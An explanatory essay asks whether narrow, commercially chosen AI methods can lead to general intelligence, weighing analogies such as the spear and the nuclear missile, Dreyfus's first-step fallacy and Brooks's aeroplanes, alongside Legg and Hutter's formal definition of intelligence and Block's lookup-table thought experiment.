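# Whether Narrow Commercial AI Methods Can Reach General Intelligence

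## What does the comparison with a spear and a nuclear missile claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has long aimed both to build machines that do particular jobs well, such as playing chess or recommending films, and to build a machine that can do, or learn to do, whatever a person's mind can. Companies have sold programs for particular jobs for decades, and people still dispute whether each success also brings the second aim closer. Sceptics sometimes say that current AI methods may have as little to do with general intelligence as a spear has to do with a nuclear missile. Both are weapons, but people did not develop the vastly more destructive missile by improving spears.

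### Narrow AI, general intelligence and tasks that pay

A narrow AI performs well on one task or a small family of tasks and is no use for others. The Santa Fe Institute's online course *Artificial Intelligence* gives chess programs, recommendation algorithms and GPS navigation as everyday examples, and adds that nobody expects a narrow system to handle even a similar task.

General intelligence is the ability to perform, or learn to perform, the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. A machine with this ability would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024; updated July 2026) still calls AGI hypothetical and reports no academic consensus on what would qualify. Goldfeder (2026) finds no consensus in industry either, and objects to treating people as the model of generality because human intelligence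 is itself specialised. The objection matters to the comparison because nobody can judge how far a spear is from a missile without knowing what a missile is. The range of tasks people can perform is still the usual standard for general intelligence, and it is an adequate one.

The sceptical argument developed around two IBM machines. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, largely by matching the words of a clue against a huge store of text. Neither could do much outside its game. In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, part of a chapter with Anna Salamon from about that time, Muehlhauser points out that Watson would be "helpless" in a pond or at original science.

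Narrow systems can do important work. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) puts Deep Blue in the same class as AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which won its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. Narrow systems can also succeed at hard tasks. Watson won at *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence, though AI researchers of earlier decades would have thought it necessary, according to *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

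A commercially viable task is one that someone will pay to have a machine do, at the quality and price now possible. Chess matches and quiz shows fit that description only loosely, because IBM got publicity from them and later sold Watson's technology for other uses.

The methods of 2026 instead train large neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. A procedure called gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers to reduce the network's errors. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network usually learns to predict the next piece of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and reward. The result is a single general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that handles many kinds of task on instruction.

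Such a model is hard to call narrow in the sense that Deep Blue was. LessWrong's reference page *Narrow AI* treats the distinction between narrow and general AI as a matter of degree, and places large language models fairly far toward the general end, though short of people, because the domain of text is so wide. Applying the spear comparison to these models therefore requires a claim about their methods and why developers chose them, because the models are no longer narrow enough to support the comparison themselves.

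### Where the comparison comes from

The spear wording has no known author. The nearest documented version is in *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) and its comments on LessWrong. This was a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The appeal cited Watson's win as a sign that the field was "making steady progress".

One reader asked whether anybody believed that. The reader saw Watson as a few machine-learning algorithms that played *Jeopardy!* "in an extremely artificial way", much as chess engines play chess. A commenter brought up a clue from the category "US Cities". A person who does not know the answer can work it out by thinking of big cities likely to have two airports, recalling the airports' names, and checking which sound like a battle or a war hero. Midway was a battle, so the city is Chicago, but Watson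 answered Toronto. The commenter concluded that Watson had the facts but could not devise a new procedure for using them. An opponent replied that whatever people do when they devise a procedure is itself an algorithm, "just a more complicated one".

The sceptic answered that reply by saying that, by the same reasoning, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is just a more complicated Qassam, a crude short-range rocket. Someone else described the ICBM as "just" a bow and arrow with better guidance, more energy and a more destructive payload. The sceptic agreed, and added that the step from one to the other probably took thousands of years. The sceptic doubted that general AI would take so long, and later settled on a milder comparison with rocket science in 1900, when armies had crude rockets but did not know how to build what came a century later. The opponent immediately agreed with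 this comparison.

The missile examples in this exchange all illustrate difficulty. The bow, the Qassam and the ICBM belong to one line of development, however long, and the rocketry of 1900 did lead to the missiles of the Cold War. The spear comparison requires a break in that line, so that improving the earlier weapon does not lead to the later one. The reader who found Watson's approach artificial came closer to this idea than anyone who mentioned a rocket.

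Alexander Kruel, whom Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, identifies as the LessWrong user XiXiDu, made related arguments while interviewing experts about the risks of AI. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), Kruel granted that expert systems, programs for one specialist job, outperform people within their range, but argued that this did not mean anyone could combine them into a single coherent agent. Kruel also reasoned that a system with one ability can use the most efficient method for it, while a general mind gives up some efficiency at every task in exchange for flexibility. If that is right, one should expect superhuman skill at a single task from a machine that is far from general.

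Kruel's *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012) uses a different weapon, the antimatter bomb, to argue that something can be physically possible and still out of reach. Half a gram of antimatter would match the Hiroshima explosion, but by Kruel's figure producing that much would take two billion years. Kruel was mainly attacking the idea that an AI might improve itself to superhuman level very quickly. Neither this post nor the 2011 post contains the spear comparison. The 2011 post predicts that people will reach general AI by painstakingly optimising expert systems over a long time, which is close to the opposite of what the spear comparison implies.

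### The argument in steps

Without the weapons, the argument runs as follows.

1. Current methods solve tasks by other means than brains do.
2. Developers choose these methods because they pay.
3. A method that developers choose because it pays need not lie on a path to general intelligence.
4. Therefore success with these methods is weak evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

The premise about brains matters because human brains are the only general intelligences that anyone has examined, so a machine that worked as they do would be using a method known to produce general intelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in *Watson* (2011), an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that matching question text to answer text is very different from what a system would have to do to show human-level general intelligence, which draws on many faculties working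 together. Testing the premise means asking how differently current models and brains solve the same tasks, and whether a general intelligence must work the way a brain does. If it need not, even a total difference between models and brains could matter little.

Premise 2 is about how methods are selected for further work. Investors and customers make that choice, and they are buying something other than progress toward AGI. *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2004 message to the SL4 mailing list, describes how this affects a single researcher. Someone who has to persuade relatives and venture capitalists becomes skilled at arguing that AI can be commercially viable, and that becomes the goal. A public success can mislead in a similar way. The day after Watson's win, a writer for The New Atlantis called the machine essentially a search engine with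 some basic language processing on top, and saw no remarkable innovation in its methods. The premise can be tested by looking at which AI products in the past led to general models and which did not.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A "path" here means technical descent, in which later methods reuse the parts or ideas of earlier ones. The premise is hard to deny as worded, since plenty of profitable software has not led to any interesting later methods. But "need not" expresses only a possibility, which isn't enough to make evidence weak.

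It also matters what counts as the method. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes a learning algorithm from the program it turns into. A finished Go program is narrow, since asking it to play chess makes no sense, but the algorithm that learned Go is less narrow. When the company DeepMind applied its Go-learning system AlphaZero to chess, it reached world-champion strength within a day, and then did the same at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 2011 Kruel had asked why no learning algorithm had yet taught itself chess from the rules alone, so this part of the sceptical case is out of date. Deep Blue got most of its chess knowledge from its engineers and had no general learning algorithm that could be applied to another game. Premise 3 is therefore much safer for Deep Blue than for a learning algorithm, though AlphaZero's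 range was limited to board games it could play against itself. The premise also depends on when progress in one technology is progress toward another, and on whether training for commercially valuable tasks produces abilities that carry over to tasks nobody trained for.

The step to the conclusion is a matter of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that a method lies on a path to general intelligence, and S the observation that it sells. Bayes' rule gives:

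odds of H after seeing S = odds of H before × P(S if H is true) / P(S if H is false)

S affects the result only through the fraction at the end. If companies drop whatever fails to sell, the methods that remain will be commercial successes whether or not they lead to general intelligence, and the fraction will be close to 1. To use invented figures, if the fraction were 0.9/0.8, a person who began 20 per cent confident in H would end at 22 per cent. If S were instead the observation that one method does well at many tasks its makers never trained it for, the fraction might be 0.6/0.1, and the same person would end at 60 per cent. The argument can therefore be right about sales figures and still leave open what other kinds of success would show.

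That depends on whether success at some tasks predicts success at others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, warns against assuming that a system has broad capacities because it excels at one type of task, or that it lacks them solely because of a blunder on an easy one. By this standard, Watson's Toronto answer was also weak evidence that it lacked broad capacities. The many tasks it could not attempt were better evidence.

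### No progress, limited progress or unmeasurable progress

People who accept these premises can draw conclusions of different strengths. The strongest is that current methods represent no progress at all. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this. It lists six problems, including hierarchical planning, continual learning and data efficiency, and denies that large language models have made progress on any of them. Real progress on just one of these problems would refute the claim, as would the use of a single component of today's systems in a later general one. The premises don't support the claim either, because a method that need not lead to general intelligence may still do so.

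A more cautious sceptic accepts that the progress is real but expects it to stop short of general intelligence. One reader quoted by Alexander imagines a Stone Age man who piles up rocks and envisions a Dubai skyscraper. The pile can keep growing for some time, but rock lacks the right properties for a skyscraper, which has to wait for steel. This view is harder to refute than a flat denial of progress because every gain is compatible with a limit somewhere above it. A weakness that persists as models improve and results from the method itself would support it. The question is then whether the weaknesses of current models call for a different kind of method. If they do, it matters whether current AI could help find that method, which a rock pile or a spear could not do.

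The remaining and most modest conclusion is that nobody can measure the progress from here. Muehlhauser's draft takes roughly this view of building an AI from scratch rather than copying a brain. We do not know what it takes, so we do not know what groundwork is missing or how long it will need. Another of Alexander's readers pictures an engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who sees gunpowder weapons improving and warns of explosions that will destroy whole cities. The engineer is right about the outcome but cannot forecast its date or its nature. Of the three conclusions, the premises best support this one. It is also the least useful to a sceptic, because the remaining distance might be short if nobody can measure it.

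Alexander thought the path to AGI "pretty straight" because human brains look like much larger rat brains, and because one basic method, training a general learner on a great deal of data, had already produced essays, music and pictures. He allowed that this approach might stall over motivation and attention. He objected to the metaphors because each side picks its cases with hindsight, so worry about AI looks sensible or foolish depending on whether people would have been right to worry about the thing it is compared to. The same objection applies to the spear. The spear and the rocketry of 1900 both came before the nuclear missile and were far weaker, but the missile developed only from rocketry.

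## When is progress in one technology progress toward another?

A nuclear missile combines a delivery system and a warhead, which have separate histories. The delivery system needs propulsion, guidance and enough range to reach another continent. The warhead releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei (fission) or joining light ones (fusion). A spear shares the delivery system's purpose of doing harm at a distance, but it has almost nothing in common with the warhead, which came from nuclear physics, a science that began only in the 1890s.

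### How big a break the bomb was

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues to the future of AI, has measured how far nuclear weapons departed from the earlier trend in explosives. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates each explosive by the number of kilograms of TNT that would match one kilogram of it. Earlier chemical explosives scored around 1 to 3. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, weighed about five tons and exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, so it scored roughly 4,000. AI Impacts counts this jump as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend. Chemists could not have matched Fat Man even in 7,000 years, because chemical bonds do not hold that much energy.

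The jump in explosive power came from a change in the source of energy. Older explosives also used chain reactions, as AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out, but nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and nothing in nature falls in between. Engineers also could not start with a weak nuclear weapon and improve it. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, an explosion requires a critical mass, enough material to keep the reaction going, so even the first bomb had to be enormously powerful by earlier standards.

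The Fat Man atomic bomb was no clear advance in explosive energy per dollar, so a buyer who looked only at price could have missed the largest change in the history of explosives. AI Impacts roughly estimates that, in 2014 prices, the energy of a ton of TNT cost about $16,800 from one more bomb of this type in 1946, or about $111,000 counting the full cost of the wartime programme. A ton of actual TNT had cost about $10,400 in 1920, though that figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

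The speed of weapon delivery also jumped. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic rose from 5.8 knots on Columbus's second voyage in 1493 to 288 knots in a Lockheed Constellation in 1945. In 1957 the Soviet R-7 missile raised it to about 10,000 knots, a gain that would have taken about 500 years at the earlier rate. Yet the R-7's engineers had learned from the German V-2 and older rockets, so even this jump built on earlier technology.

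A jump in performance is a poor guide to whether engineers have changed methods. Grace (2020) studied 37 technological trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* and reports ten jumps that were each equal to more than a century of earlier progress. One was the SS Great Eastern of 1858, an iron steamship whose main novelty was its size. Physicists replaced the basic design of particle accelerators several times, but AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* records no jump of more than ten years in their performance.

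### Trees, aeroplanes and towers

Critics of AI have used comparisons like the spear for half a century. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. Dreyfus later called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a name from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) explains that calling an early success a first step assumes there will be a successful last step.

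Machine translation researchers in the 1950s quickly built mechanical dictionaries that replaced words one at a time, and many of them expected a working translator soon. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research over ten years. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) recounts Bar-Hillel's report that the researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. The episode suggests that early success misleads people because researchers start with the easy parts, and progress on those is little evidence of progress on the rest. Machines do translate well now, but they use neural networks that learn from text rather than improved versions of the dictionaries.

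In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applies the point to more recent systems. She describes four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. One is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that any striking result is progress towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Like Dreyfus, she names the obstacle as common sense, the everyday understanding that people use without noticing. Naming it is more useful than the analogy alone, because researchers can test a machine for common sense.

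Mitchell's examples are Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, each of which somebody had announced as a step toward something larger. The general-purpose models of 2026 draw little from Deep Blue or Watson, but they reuse much of GPT-3's design and training. Some successes are therefore steps toward something larger, even though it is a fallacy to assume that all of them are.

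In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Brooks (2020) compares AI research with the development of flight. The research that began in 1956 produced balloons, kites and gliders. Around 2010, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, supplied the equivalent of an engine light and powerful enough for an aeroplane. Aeroplanes went on to transform war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects AI to change the world as much. But he likens reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which would require someone to invent rockets, because even a century of improvements to aeroplanes would not be enough. Brooks adds that nobody knows how hard this will be. If the Earth had twice its diameter, today's chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit, and AI researchers do not know how strong their equivalent of gravity is.

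Of these comparisons, Brooks's is the most relevant to the premise that developers choose methods because they are profitable. Aeroplanes made a lot of money, but an airline's profits were never evidence that its aircraft were getting closer to reaching the Moon. A reader of Brooks's post objected that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas many useful partial minds may lie between current AI and a human mind. The reader preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. People once thought that only a vital force could make the molecules of living things, but chemists then learned to make more and more complex ones. The reader conceded that useful intermediate products might also encourage people to keep improving methods that cannot reach general intelligence.

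The gunpowder and stone-tower comparisons come from a 2021 debate. The economist Daron Acemoglu had written in the Washington Post that almost all progress in AI "has little to do with the imagined Artificial General Intelligence". Scott Alexander objected in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the article gave no argument against danger from future AI. Readers then argued over whether narrow AI leads toward general intelligence.

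Both comparisons involve a missing discovery from outside the field. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, the reader who imagined an engineer in Constantinople in 1400 points out that nobody had yet discovered uranium or knew what an isotope was. No amount of attention to cannons would have supplied that knowledge. The reader with the Stone Age tower makes a similar point about steel, since the chemistry of iron ore looks unconnected to building something tall. In the original thread on Astral Codex Ten, that reader used the tower to explain what it might mean for AI to have no *known* path to general intelligence, a smaller claim than that no path exists. The example is imperfect because the Dubai tower, now called the Burj Khalifa, is mostly concrete, an artificial stone, with steel inside to take the tension that stone cannot.

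### Three tests

These comparisons all describe real improvement that falls short of a goal, but for different reasons. Three questions separate the reasons.

1. Mechanism: does the later technology work by the same process that engineers are improving in the earlier one?
2. Ceiling: does improving the earlier technology raise a quantity that the later one needs, with no known limit below the required level?
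3. Supply: does the earlier technology provide tools, materials or knowledge for building the later one?

If the answers on mechanism and ceiling are both yes, improving the earlier technology may be enough to reach the later one. If only the answer on supply is yes, improvement alone will fail, but the work still counts as progress toward the later technology because it leaves its builders less to do.

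The spear does badly on all three criteria. A spear in flight and a warhead that has separated from its rocket both coast under gravity, but they share almost no other mechanism. The thrower's arm limits the spear's range to about a hundred metres, and spear-makers contributed almost nothing to rocket engineering. The spear shares no mechanism at all with the explosive inside the warhead.

Progress in gunpowder comes closer to being progress toward the atomic bomb. Gunpowder's successors, the chemical explosives, worked by a different mechanism from the bomb and had a much lower limit on their power. But Fat Man's designers surrounded its plutonium with chemical explosives, which compressed the metal enough to produce a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The craft that began with gunpowder therefore supplied an essential part of the bomb. It would have been wrong to tell the engineer in Constantinople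 that gunpowder had nothing to do with weapons that destroy cities, even though the engineer could not have designed one.

The result is also mixed for aeroplanes as progress toward reaching the Moon. Wings need air to push against and jet engines need its oxygen, so neither works in space, and thinning air limits how high an aeroplane can fly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) lists six jumps in the greatest height reached by a man-made object, and none came from aeroplanes. They came from balloons, a long-range German gun, V-2 rockets and some pellets launched in 1957. But the aeroplane industry did help supply what the Moon landings needed. Brooks accepts that the two technologies are "not completely disjoint", and Grumman, a maker of naval fighters, built the craft that landed astronauts on the Moon.

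It is hard to tell in advance where a technology will stop improving. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that about sixty years separate the Wright brothers' first aeroplane from the jumbo jet, and that sixty years later airliners were much the same but 30 per cent more fuel-efficient. The commenter thought AI might level off in the same way, perhaps at a program that could write newspaper articles and not much more. Language models have since gone well past that point, but the general warning still applies, because knowing of no limit is far from proving that none exists.

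Another commenter in that discussion pointed to a kind of supply peculiar to AI: a sufficiently capable neural network might design a better one.

### Chess, where gradual improvement was enough

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program he wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess.

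By 1972, Dreyfus saw no way for chess programs to avoid being overwhelmed by the number of possible move sequences unless they had a sense of the whole position. That number multiplies with every move a player looks ahead, so a program that counts through the sequences soon has too many to examine. MacHack, one of the better programs of the period, once spent fifteen minutes on a single move and considered 26,000 possibilities, while a human player considers 100 or perhaps 200. Dreyfus concluded that people first use their sense of the whole position to "zero in" on a promising part of the board, and only then work through particular moves.

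This argument was good and may well have been right about people, but Deep Blue won in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. It used the same basic mechanism as the programs of the 1950s, searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions. Programs played better as they searched deeper, and nobody had found a limit below championship level. Deep Blue also benefited from methods that earlier programs had used to skip hopeless moves, and from the computer industry's faster chips. On all three tests, chess programs were on a path to a champion.

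Dreyfus offered two pictures of what might be going wrong in AI. In the first, progress resembles acceleration towards the speed of light, where each gain takes more energy than the last. In the second, researchers face a discontinuity, like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon, and need entirely different techniques. Chess turned out to fit the first picture, but computing power grew fast enough to meet the rising demand. Researchers in 1972 would have found the two hard to tell apart, since in both a promising start is followed by disappointment. Chess does not settle the larger dispute, because playing chess is itself a narrow goal. It does show that a persuasive account of why a method must fail can be wrong, even when the method works nothing like a person.

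### What a comparison leaves open

People can compare aeroplanes with moon rockets because both exist. Nobody has built an artificial general intelligence, so nobody can check directly whether it would share a mechanism with current methods. Spears improved for thousands of years without getting closer to missiles, so a similar gap between current AI and general intelligence is possible, but only evidence about AI can show whether it exists.

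Brooks acknowledges that he formed his beliefs about AI first and then found an analogy that fitted them. The analogy explains those beliefs well but gives nobody else a reason to hold them. In the nuclear case, physics provides the reason because it explains why there is a gap between chemical and nuclear energy, with nothing in between. AI Impacts finds that this jump "has no obvious analog in AI". A sceptic who wants to rely on the missile analogy has to find such an analog, for example an ability that current methods lack for an identifiable reason and that further training cannot supply.

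Dreyfus understood that a run of failures was not enough of an argument. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus insisted that the 1972 book had also explained why AI programs failed where they did. That is the right kind of argument, even though progress in chess counted against it. Mitchell's appeal to common sense is similar, but Mitchell also reported that researchers still disagreed over whether bigger networks and more data could produce real understanding.

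It has become harder since then to say what is missing. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a post from around GPT-5's launch in 2025, denies that current AI is general and suggests that it may lack memory, continuous learning, judgement or insight. The post also admits that each of these is debatable and that what is missing is unknown. There may still be a gap, but a list of things that models cannot yet do is much weaker evidence of a gap than the known limit on the energy in a chemical bond.

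## Must a general intelligence work the way a brain does?

The sceptic's first premise is that current methods work differently from brains. This counts against those methods only if general intelligence requires working like a brain. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether a mind needs a brain like ours, at first focusing on pain.

### One function, many mechanisms

In the 1950s, some philosophers held that every mental state is a brain state, just as water is H2O. Putnam argued against this view in *The nature of mental states* (1967), proposing that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, which means a state identified by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. His main argument was that if a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, but hunger has a different physical and chemical basis in each, then the brain-state theory "has collapsed" (quoted in *Putnam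 on identity theory*).

Philosophers call the general idea multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes it as the claim that many distinct physical kinds can realise the same psychological kind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, early critics replied that if all examples of memory are alike, they may share some physical or neural property after all.

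Even if Putnam was right, his octopus example suggests only that a mind could be made of different material, not that it could be organised differently, because on his account a hungry octopus and a hungry mammal are in the same functional state. A sceptic can therefore accept that a mind could be made of silicon and still object that a language model organises its calculations in the wrong way.

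In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which systems can be described and compared. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A shop till and a child with a pencil both add, so they match at the computational level, but they use different algorithms, since the till adds in binary and the child carries tens. Their physical parts differ too. Deep Blue and Kasparov likewise both chose good chess moves, but by different algorithms.

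Putnam's octopus shows at most that the implementation can vary, while the sceptic's premise is mainly about algorithms. The philosopher Ned Block addressed algorithms in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by imagining Martians who behave just like us. We trade with them and publish in their journals. Then psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. The difference might be like that between a machine that draws conclusions directly from English sentences and one that first translates them into an artificial language whose logic is easier to follow. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians were not intelligent after all. That seems right, but the example assumes that the Martians can do everything we can, so it leaves open whether any algorithm very different from ours could do so.

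Aeroplanes are the usual real example of a machine that does what an animal does by different means. Inventors who built flapping machines mostly failed, and success came with fixed wings and a separate engine. But engineers abandoned only the bird's means of propulsion and kept the aerodynamics, since an airliner stays up as a gliding gull does, by pushing air downwards. Whether an airliner has matched the bird depends on which tasks are compared, because it cannot, for example, land on a branch. The same is true of comparisons between machines and people.

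In an often-quoted remark from his keynote address *The threats to computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) called the question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Scott Alexander applies the remark to AI in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. He writes that even if an engineer proved that no swimming happens anywhere in a submarine's reactor, the submarine could still launch its missiles. Dijkstra was dismissing a dispute about a word, not predicting that machines would match people. In the same address, he mocks the "dogma" that machines can do whatever we can do, only better and cheaper.

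### A definition with no mechanism in it

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out to define intelligence for any machine, however unlike a person. After reviewing many experts' definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's situation is. Their formula is:

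Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that have computable probabilities and never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
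- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that the weighted rewards are added up, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score, the agent's universal intelligence.

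A simple example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 12 bits, and perfect play earns a total reward of 1 in each. The first two are simplified from Legg and Hutter's examples. In the switching game, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In the slide game, the agent earns a small reward each turn it rests at the bottom of a playground slide, or it can climb for no reward and then earn a larger one on the way down. The third is chess.

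| Environment | Weight | Reward for a chess specialist | Reward for a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching game | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Slide game | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total (Υ) | | 0.0065 | 0.0875 |

Although the learner cannot play chess, it scores about thirteen times as high as the specialist. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that only records which actions brought rewards after which observations.

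The result depends heavily on the weights. If all three environments counted equally, the specialist would win, with an average of 0.40 against 0.33. Legg and Hutter justify their weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance in many environments but rejects this justification. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the programming system used to measure complexity, though they expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents.

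Legg and Hutter's formula scores only an agent's behaviour, so two agents that always act alike get the same score, whether or not they have neurons, use search or understand anything. The formula also does not treat people as the standard. Legg and Hutter suspect that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from our particular senses.

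AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment in E that could have produced its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones, then works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. A brain does nothing like this, yet Hutter proved that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and searching through all the futures would take far too long anyway. The measure is similarly hard to turn into a practical test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, it is computable only in the limit.

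Alexander Kruel and Ben Goertzel both doubted that theoretical work such as AIXI helps much in understanding any intelligence that could be built. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel accepts that AIXI proves a general theory of intelligence exists, but thinks it is as far from real human-level intelligence as an abstract computer with infinite memory is from a supercomputer with the brain's computing capacity. He also quotes Goertzel, who called the theory "beautiful math" but found that attempts to scale it down to a realistic size had worked only on very simple toy problems.

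AIXI is poor evidence about real machines. It assumes unlimited computing power, which makes trying everything work as well as insight, so it cannot show that a machine with limited computing power could be general without resembling a brain. This does not undermine Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, because a measure of intelligence does not have to explain how to build it. But they deliberately leave computing resources out of the definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. That is reasonable for a definition, but resources matter a great deal when the question is whether a particular method can ever reach general intelligence.

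### The machine that looks up its answers

Block also gave the best argument that how a system produces its behavior matters to whether it is intelligent. The number of different conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. In his thought experiment, a huge team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party's replies all make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them in a machine. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It does the same at every turn, matching the whole conversation so far.

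This machine would reply sensibly to anything and would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only passing each one's moves to the other.

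Block concludes that our concept of intelligence excludes even perfect behaviour if the process behind it is too crude, though his Martian example shows that the process need not be like ours. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care about the process, because a lookup table that succeeded in a huge range of environments would be an amazing machine whether or not it understood anything. If general intelligence means the ability to perform tasks, their argument is stronger, since a complete table would perform every task it covered.

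But nobody could build a complete table. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. If only 10^15 of them made sense, and an hour's test used 100, there would be 10^1500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument is about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. The table's size still matters for judging real machines, though Block does not argue this. Any table that someone could actually build would leave out almost all possible conversations, so the way a machine gets its answers affects whether it can handle new cases.

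An examiner can learn something about a machine's mechanism without opening it, but only by asking questions that its builders did not prepare for. Addition is a small example. There are a trillion ordered pairs of whole numbers below one million. A machine that looks up sums in a table of a million entries can add one in a million of these pairs, while a machine that follows a short procedure for carrying digits can add them all. Both get full marks if the examiner asks only for sums in the table, but the first fails almost immediately if the examiner picks new sums at random.

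Legg and Hutter describe a more realistic case. When we give someone an IQ test, we assume that the person is more than a bundle of routines for answering IQ questions. That is safe with people, but a computer could be such a bundle, with one program for number series, another for patterns of shapes and another for verbal analogies. It might earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. So the same score can justify different predictions about a person and a machine, because we know the person's score did not come from such a bundle. François Chollet later tried to deal with this problem by defining intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

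### What a general learner has to assume

A system that does more than look up answers must guess about cases it has not seen. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem: roughly, all methods of making such guesses do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

For example, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. If all eight possible strings are equally likely, every strategy is right half the time. But suppose 000 and 111 each turn up a quarter of the time, and the other six strings share the remaining half equally. Guessing that the third digit will match the second is then right two times in three. The strategy does better only because the strings have become more regular in a way that happens to suit it.

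Some critics argue from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, which gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. People are also learners, so if the theorem ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would rule it out in people too. General intelligence requires only the ability to perform the range of tasks that people can, and those tasks are a tiny and highly structured part of all conceivable problems.

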